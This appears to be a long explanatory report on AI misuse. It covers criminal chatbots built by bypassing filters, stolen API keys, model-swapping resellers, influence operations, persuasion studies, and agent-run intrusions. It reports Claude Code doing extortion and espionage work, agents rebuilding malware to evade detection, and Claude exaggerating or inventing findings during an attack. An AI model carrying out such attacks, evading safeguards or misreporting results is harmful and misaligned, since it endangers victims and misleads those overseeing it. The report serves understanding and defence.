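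Surveys can reach people who never file a complaint. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* draws on a survey of 4,682 American adults in March and April 2026. About nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or digital scam attempt, and 17% had lost money to one, including people who later got it back. Both figures cover attacks and scams of every kind, with or without AI, but CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, published in October, presented them under a headline about AI fuelling fraud. Experts told CBS that AI makes scams cheaper and easier to run, which is plausible, but the survey figures do not measure this.

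### Using ChatGPT to spot scams

People also use chatbots to check whether a message is a scam. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI said that people did this on ChatGPT millions of times a month, and estimated that they used it to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it to commit them. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help someone recognise the scam and advise them on how to stay safe.

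The ratio does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. Someone who checks a suspicious text usually protects one person, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands. Many people who check a message are already suspicious and might have ignored it anyway. OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises, and a scammer's request to translate a friendly message may look innocent.

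Even if the estimate is accurate, it implies a lot of misuse. If people used ChatGPT to check for scams three million times a month, a ratio of three to one would mean that scammers used it a million times. The estimate is "up to" three to one, so the ratio could be lower, which would mean more misuse. OpenAI did not publish an error rate for the checks, and a victim wrongly told that a scam is genuine may send money more confidently.

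## Fake AI services, criminal chatbots and stolen access

Scammers also take advantage of people who want to use a chatbot. Some offer the public fake versions of well-known AI products, while others sell criminals chatbots that will supposedly answer any request. Other sellers offer cheap access to leading models, often through stolen keys and accounts. Buyers often can't tell which model they are using or whether they will receive anything.

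### Fake apps and AI tools

When Derner and Batistič warned about fake ChatGPT applications in 2023, ChatGPT existed mainly as a website, so an application with its name usually came from somebody other than OpenAI. OpenAI has since released official applications, which imitators can copy. In June 2026, *AI hype becomes the latest weapon in cybercrime* (Sandle, 2026) described a Microsoft warning that attackers were disguising malicious links, files and messages as AI tools, updates or access requests. In July, *Be careful where you click* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had joined Microsoft and Google among the most impersonated brands online.

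These disguises suit workplaces where staff often try new AI products, because someone who expects to install a new tool may run a file that would otherwise look suspicious. ChatGPT's high rank among impersonated brands may reflect its popularity, since a well-known name is more useful to criminals. The ranking does not measure how many people fell for the imitations.

Anthropic describes a more elaborate version, in which criminals set up websites that claimed to offer discounted access to several leading models. Visitors were told to install software that often imitated products such as Claude Code. The software collected the passwords and session tokens on the device and sent them to the criminals. A session token keeps someone logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need the password. If the victim reset a stolen key or account, the software sent the new credentials as well, so replacing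 a key does little good until the victim has removed the malware.

### WormGPT, FraudGPT and the Malla survey

WormGPT and FraudGPT went on sale in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. Their sellers promised chatbots that would write malware, phishing e-mails and scam web pages. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT, made between 20 July and 12 September 2023 and worth $28,325 in total. WormGPT's seller later announced its closure, blaming media pressure.

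The researchers could not test either product. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, whose websites all promised to e-mail access automatically after payment, but received nothing. Other people complained on underground forums that the same had happened to them. The $28,325 therefore shows that criminals were willing to pay for such a chatbot, but not how many received one that worked. WormGPT's sales website was still online in June 2024.

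*Malla*, short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic survey of this trade. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found only 25 that advertised such services. Several listings promoted the same product, leaving 14 distinct services. They also found 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate platforms where people can publish customised chatbots. Of these 212 services and projects, 93% could produce malicious code, 42% phishing e-mails and 17% scam websites.

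Most of the sellers and publishers had not built their own models. The researchers identified eight underlying models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and open-weight models without safeguards. Some people had found wording that got past a mainstream provider's filters and packaged it as a product, while others had put a chat window in front of an unfiltered model.

This dependence made the services fragile. The researchers obtained working copies of nine, but by March 2024 only four still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models behind them, and two because their websites had shut down. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements would have overestimated the number of working services.

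Some of the products did work. Two were good at writing malicious code that ran and evaded antivirus scanners, and a third wrote readable phishing e-mails that got past a spam filter. These tests date from 2023 and used models that are now far out of date.

The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. This is weak evidence of crime, though Lin and colleagues call it alarming. They used a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content to find candidate projects, then kept any that gave at least one usable answer in three tries at a malicious request. A project could therefore be included even if most of its visitors wanted erotic role-play.

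### Criminal chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Security companies describe a growing market for AI crime tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) concluded in November 2025 that the underground trade in AI tools had matured that year and made cybercrime easier for people with little skill. Almost every notable tool advertised help with phishing. Sellers had also copied legitimate software companies by offering free versions with advertisements and paid tiers with more features. In June 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported a similar account in *Infosecurity Europe* from Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon, under a headline about a surge in AI crime tools.

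Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 discussion threads from the forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read a sample of more than 3,000 closely. They found much excitement about criminal chatbots and many requests for free access, but few accounts of anyone using them successfully. Many people who had tried one said it was not particularly useful or could not produce working code without expert help. Interest had declined since early 2024.

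People who said they had made one widely reported service largely agreed. When they left the market, they described it as just ChatGPT without restrictions. They said anyone could get equal or better results by bypassing ChatGPT's own filters or by downloading GPT-J, the free open-weight model they had used. They also complained that the press had exaggerated what they had built.

Google's analysts used advertisements and the academics used forum discussions, which may explain much of their disagreement. Advertisements can multiply even if the products disappoint, because they show only what sellers hope to sell. Forum discussions show what buyers think, but successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members do share their methods where AI has helped them, such as filling websites with generated articles to earn advertising money. Their silence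 about criminal chatbots therefore suggests that these have helped them less, at least on these open forums. The study did not cover invitation-only groups or state-backed hackers, so it provides little evidence about them.

Criminal chatbots also compete with free alternatives. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for mentions of uncensored models, which answer harmful requests without filtering, and found 32 relevant listings that named 61 models. About 20 of the listings promoted applications built on these models. In the rest, more experienced users explained how to set up a model at home to people who did not want to pay for a criminal service.

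Better filters in mainstream chatbots may help keep the market alive. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members grew increasingly frustrated from late 2024 because filter bypasses often stopped working within days. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security firm Sophos had found a subscription service marketed as an alternative to bypassing ChatGPT and Claude. According to Sophos, the service could actually generate malware, but this does not show that the malware was better than the ready-made programs criminals already share.

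Frustrated buyers are also easy to cheat. In December 2026, *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that darknet sellers were passing off ordinary models as special AI for hacking. Experts told the newspaper that these models were safe and that customers were overpaying for them. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) attributed the warning to the Russian security company Positive Technologies and said that the sellers were targeting beginners. Beginners are the least able to recognise a common model under a new name, and criminals who feel cheated cannot easily complain to the police.

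### Why thieves want API keys

Many criminals prefer a leading commercial model to one made for crime. Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026 and found that large numbers of forum members had started using Claude since January, mostly for ordinary programming tasks for their illegal businesses. They had already found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbots. Some buyers wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits, while others wanted to regain access after a ban.

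A stolen API key lets a thief use computing at the owner's expense, which matters more now that a single agent can work for hours and run up a large bill. Anthropic points out that the key can also be resold. Brokers supply stolen keys to resellers, who switch to a new key whenever one is used up.

A stolen key also helps hide the thief, because the provider's records link the activity to the legitimate owner. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, spreading his requests across several of them so that they blended in with the owners' requests. An owner who rarely checks the account may learn of the theft only from the bill or when the provider bans the account for something the thief did.

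In the thefts that Anthropic investigated, criminals took access keys from its customers rather than breaking into Anthropic's own systems. Fraudulent resellers most often got their stolen access from keys that customers had accidentally left in public code, websites or mobile applications. Thieves search these places automatically. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android applications and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in them.

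AI agents have created new ways for keys to leak. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 520 add-ons for AI agents that exposed passwords or keys, with 1,708 separate security problems. Nearly three-quarters of the problems came from debug messages, which software prints to help programmers find faults. In an ordinary program, these messages may appear only on the programmer's screen, but agent software feeds them back to the language model, so any key they contain becomes part of the conversation.

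AI agents can also publish API keys themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 pieces of text that matched the format of an API key, posted by 101 agents. The researchers did not confirm that the keys worked, so some may have been examples or fakes.

### Resellers that switch the model

A discount on a leading model can be legitimate, but a reseller with stolen keys can undercut any honest price because someone else pays for the computing. A reseller can also offer a discount by secretly supplying a cheaper model. For example, if a provider charges $10 for a certain amount of work, a reseller might charge $5, send the requests to a weaker model that costs $1, and keep the remaining $4.

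A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different company's or developer's model. The software that customers used to connect also installed a program that stole their Anthropic account credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic does not say how many people the group deceived or how much it earned.

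Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have noticed a marked increase in a similar fraud on criminal forums, in which sellers pretend to offer access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive subscriptions. Forum members have noticed the increase too.

People with honest purposes also buy from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resold access to leading models without explaining how they obtained it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. High prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions drive this demand. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access to its API in China or Russia. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down before the study ended.

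Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services by sending them specially chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. This method, called fingerprinting, works because models tend to respond differently. The researchers tested 24 connections, each sold as a particular model. Eleven failed the identity check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's.

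On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. A clinic that relied on the resellers' answers could harm a patient, although a customer who only wanted help with an e-mail might never notice a substitution.

The study shows that a customer cannot rely on the model name in an advertisement. It does not show that the operators meant to deceive anyone, because fingerprinting gives a probability rather than proof, and technical faults can also make a model perform badly. Its identity checks cover only three of the 17 services.

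Even a reseller that supplies the right model can be dangerous. The connections from customer to reseller and from reseller to provider are normally encrypted, but the reseller has to decrypt the messages in between. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that this lets a dishonest intermediary copy any secrets it finds or change the instructions that an agent receives. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found malicious intermediaries in operation that could do both. Some intermediaries also store and sell their customers' conversations.

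### Buying access and protecting keys

The simplest protection is to get AI products from the provider's own website, or through an app store link on that website, rather than from an advertisement or an unexpected message. Companies can also buy access through authorised distributors, such as Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offers OpenAI's models. Anthropic advises customers to use only authorised channels and to be wary of any discount that requires them to send their data and passwords through an unknown intermediary.

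Anyone who has installed a suspicious AI tool should remove it before changing passwords, or change them from another device. Logging out of all sessions also helps, because a thief with a session token may still have access after a password change.

Companies should protect API keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems, and keep them out of public code, mobile applications and chat messages. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that platforms that run agents need to limit what each key can do, record its use, and make it easy to cancel or replace. Using a separate key for each application makes unusual activity easier to trace and lets a company cancel one key without interrupting the other applications. A spending limit, where the provider offers one, caps the bill a thief can run up.

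A leaked key needs to be replaced quickly, even if its owner deletes the file containing it, because someone may already have copied it. Earlier research on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, found that many exposed keys and passwords still worked long after their owners published them. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised those affected to replace them.

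## Disinformation, spam and false identities

Like romance scammers, people who run influence operations use false identities, but they do it to sway public opinion or silence critics rather than to take money. They may work for a government, a political party or an advertising firm hired by clients.

### What operators get from a model

Operators use language models to produce text in bulk. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, worded to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The same person used the same template for commercial spam advertising shops. In Bangladesh, one person used Claude to invent at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false news stories for videos aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024.

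Models also help operators translate text and publish under invented names. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a probably Russian operator whose articles on African politics often appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one on the online profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Some operators use chatbots mainly for office work, such as writing reports to their superiors.

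Operators who use a language model still have to find an audience themselves, and OpenAI's Ben Nimmo thought they would struggle without a credible way to put their content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024).

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind. They would have to know what the operators wanted, survey the audience before and after, and separate the operation's effect from everything else people had heard. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), written before Nimmo joined OpenAI, proposes measuring how far a message spreads from where the operators planted it, which is easier to observe. Its six categories are now the usual way to compare operations.

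| Category | How far the message spreads | Example from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters, which died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | A pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
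| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | An actor's post linking 5G telephone networks to COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party e-mails, after which senior officials resigned |

The scale measures potential impact. A politician may repeat a false claim in a debate and persuade nobody, and an operation can reach Category Six by calling for violence that never happens. In 2016 a Russian organisation arranged two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring firearms to one. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still put the operation in Category Six, because investigators who had discovered it beforehand would have needed to act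 urgently.

### Seventy websites and one radio station

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. According to Anthropic, the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The agency sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests that it sold influence to whoever paid. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts promoted the articles.

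Most of this material drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic found no sign that it had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts, and rated the operation Category Two. Mass production made the network easier to recognise. In September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. Most of the material supported the government and Russia's Wagner mercenaries, or attacked France and the opposition. It generally read like the work of a local journalist. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to dismiss. When the operator wanted to name real people as militants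 so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

Anthropic rated this operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets spread it further. The operator did not need AI to find listeners, since the station already existed. Investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner say Wagner created and funded it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release.

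The rating does not show how many people listened, and Anthropic gives no audience figures. It also departs slightly from Nimmo's scale. He meant Category Four for messages that spread from social media to the mainstream press, but this operation began with its own station.

The French and Central African operations differed in country, language and purpose, so their ratings alone can't show that distribution explains the difference between them. A case in OpenAI's February report offers a closer comparison. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, got seven tweets from ChatGPT with a single request, and six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

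OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. Followers may not explain the whole gap in views, because views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by only about 725. Wording, timing or artificial sharing could also have contributed. The quality of the AI is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because all the tweets came from the same model and the same request.

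### Chinese campaigns with few readers

Another operator in the February report, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the operator asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The operator's reports described hundreds of staff and the use of Chinese open-weight models, so a refusal from one provider did little to hinder the work.

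OpenAI found posts that matched the campaign, but hardly anyone had seen them. On one YouTube channel, no video about Takaichi had more than four views by late November. According to the operator's own figures for a wider set of operations, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. Such a low figure is easier to believe because staff usually have reason to exaggerate their success to superiors.

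OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and belonged to a wider network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the first campaign beyond its own activity, and rated the second Category One.

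OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. Its evidence shows that Chinese operators tried to exploit public concern about electricity prices, but not that they created the concern. Some of the fake accounts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices, and OpenAI describes the debate as legitimate.

### Planted articles and a school hoax

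Operators have reached more people by getting existing publications to carry their work. In the February report, OpenAI placed the Godsin operation at the low end of Category Four because African news websites had published its articles, though its Facebook pages had achieved little. OpenAI gave an operation in Argentina the same rating for the same reason, though its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. In a 2025 case, OpenAI suspected operators had paid for at least some of their articles to appear on Latin American news sites.

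An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used seven fake journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the fake journalists' names. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that does not show how many people read the articles.

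Some of these placements required less deception than others. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one fake journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write convincingly enough for such outlets. ChatGPT plausibly gave the operators a real advantage here, because fluent English helped them reach these outlets' readers.

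Other operators built a false institution. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, but not to write the articles.

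OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

The operators of the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, and they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

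In internal reports, the operators also said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who said they supported Bandera from entering the country.

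Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The story spread because it exploited an existing dispute between Poles and Ukrainians, and because schools, journalists and a politician passed it on. ChatGPT played a small part, as the operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors. According to NPR, they sometimes took credit in these reports for events they had not caused.

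Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, rated above Category Two. The later ratings are higher, but they cover only a handful of cases that OpenAI chose to publish. The higher ratings also resulted more from planted articles and a hoax than from larger quantities of AI-written text.

### What low engagement proves

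Low engagement is good evidence that a particular set of posts failed to find readers, but weaker evidence that the operators could not have found them later. Social media companies usually notice an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas a chatbot's provider may see it while the operators are still planning. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. According to the Chinese operator, platforms also removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days.

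An early ban does not fully explain the French network's failure, because the network probably had several months to attract readers. Its operators registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped from December onwards. The network had published thousands of articles by the end.

High view counts can also mislead. One customer of an election-manipulation service in Malaysia wanted a million artificial views for a single politician's account. The service, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, ran about a thousand fake accounts and could set how many views each target received. Even genuine views may not bring attention beyond the platform. A Russian-linked operation called "Stop News" had about 255,000 views on its YouTube videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had shared them elsewhere or that the press had cited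 them.

Some operators do not want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but works less well for others. Anthropic describes people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group who had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts as a guide to his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that Claude was writing the messages. The operation rated only Category Two on the scale, but a false message from a trusted friend could put someone inside Iran in danger.

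The Chinese operator also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims, but a campaign to silence one person can succeed even if the public never sees it.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. None of the providers' cases includes that comparison. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

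### Experiments on political persuasion

Experiments can compare people who see a text with people who don't, because researchers decide who sees it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model that argued for one side.

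The models changed people's opinions. Extra training for persuasion increased their effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models made less difference. The most effective methods led models to make more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate.

Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a short message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a newer model, the difference was 52%. Most of the operations that providers have exposed used the less persuasive format, written posts and articles.

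The participants had agreed to take part and knew they should pay attention, whereas someone scrolling through social media can ignore a stranger's post. The experiment therefore measures a model's effect on a willing audience. If each tweet changed the mind of one viewer in fifty, the least popular tweet in the Rybar batch would have persuaded about one person, and the most popular about 3,000.

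## Malicious code and computer intrusions

Intruders need working code and enough skill to use it inside an unfamiliar network, and language models can now provide much of both. When Derner and Batistič obtained code that tested for a known software flaw in 2023, a person still had to run it, interpret the result and decide what to do next. By 2026, AI agents were doing all of this in real attacks.

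### Stages of an intrusion

An attacker usually starts by scouting for exposed computers, outdated software or leaked passwords, then breaks in, often with a stolen password or through a flaw the owner has not fixed. The first computer may hold little of value, so the attacker searches it for more passwords and uses them to reach other machines, which security specialists call lateral movement. Spies then copy documents and try to stay hidden, while criminals may sell the stolen data or threaten to publish it.

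An attacker can use a language model as an adviser, a programmer or an operator. As an adviser, the model answers questions, for example about unfamiliar software, and the attacker carries out the attack. As a programmer, it writes or corrects malware that the attacker uses elsewhere. As an operator, it is an agent that runs commands on the victim's systems, reads the results and chooses the next step. All three roles are dual use, because companies hire security testers to attack their own systems in much the same way.

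*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 reported attacks, shows that AI increasingly does some of the attack work itself. In all 27 attacks from 2024, AI only assisted a person. It did some of the work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 (16%) and in 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%).

The list relies on published reports, and a security firm has more reason to publish an attack by an AI agent than one in which a chatbot corrected a script, so the list may overstate how steep the rise was. It also includes fraud with cloned voices and faces, which accounts for all five of its entries from 2023. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

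### What 832 banned accounts asked for

In a more detailed study by Anthropic, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 banned accounts. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail to match each action to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations. Because they left out banned accounts whose activity was harder to classify, the study's percentages describe well-documented misuse rather than all the misuse that Anthropic stopped.

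About 69% of these people sought help developing attack tools, and 67% sought help with malware in particular. Nearly 65% wanted to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement.

The low figure for lateral movement partly depends on when Anthropic intervenes. If it bans someone who is still writing malware, that person cannot go on to use Claude inside a victim's network. Some attackers may also have switched to another company's model, or stopped using one, after they broke in.

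Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk account. This result partly reflects their scoring method, which gives extra weight to work inside a victim's network.

Because the score adds its three parts, an account can score high even if its user has no bad intent. Suppose each part counted for up to 10 points. A curious beginner who accidentally produced a powerful, self-spreading attack program might get 0 for the actor's threat profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for the impact. Adding these gives 17 out of 30, whereas multiplying them would give zero. The total does not predict whether anyone will carry out a successful attack.

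The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The share can also rise sharply when many scores increase only moderately, if many accounts were just below the medium-risk threshold.

The mix of activities changed less than the ratings did. The most common techniques stayed largely the same, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These modest changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

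The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor measure of how dangerous the attacker is. An espionage group with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts rated medium risk each used about as many. The group's advantage was software that let Claude carry out one step after another with little human help.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

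Claude both advised the criminal and carried out parts of the operation. It helped to break into networks, chose which data to copy, studied the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic does not report that any of the 17 victims paid.

The case shows how much one person can do with an agent, but the criminal probably had some earlier experience with intrusions, judging by the written guide to preferred methods and tools they had given Claude.

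### The 2025 espionage campaign

A month after publishing that case, Anthropic detected a campaign in which the AI needed far less supervision. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

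The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. From the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords. The estimate measures only the amount of work, and a few minutes of human judgement may have mattered more than hours of scanning.

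In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If each four-hour job takes ten minutes of a person's time, one person could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once.

The supervisor would also have to check for false results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. In 2025, Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

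The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. The campaign involved little that was new in hacking methods, but it shows how much routine work an agent can take over.

### Malware that agents rebuild

Security software often recognises malware by features of files that defenders have seen before. Once it blocks a program, the attackers have to change that program or write another, which takes time. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who automated this work. The operator's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the activity to the group known as Midnight Blizzard.

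AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. When the malware was detected, the agents changed and rebuilt it until it went unnoticed, then prepared it for use again. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI helped the group extract and organise the stolen data, which totalled hundreds of gigabytes.

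CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 government and defence organisations. But Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that appeared in the group's plans, scouting or live operations, so the number of successful intrusions may be lower.

Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, this kind of automation shifts the burden back onto defenders, who must write new detection rules faster than agents can rebuild the malware. Rebuilding a program makes its file harder to recognise, but if the program still has to steal passwords and send data out, security software that watches for such behaviour may catch it.

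### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used stolen API keys to get computing power at other people's expense, caused some of the largest known data losses in these cases. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, then posted the data on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though they may not have copied all of them.

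One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic does not provide a comparable attack without AI, so these times cannot show exactly how much faster the agents made the criminals. An operator would often set a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and leave the agent to examine the system and write the code. The operator may very often not have understood the victim's systems. The affiliates also made mistakes, and one of them exposed the address of a server used in the attacks.

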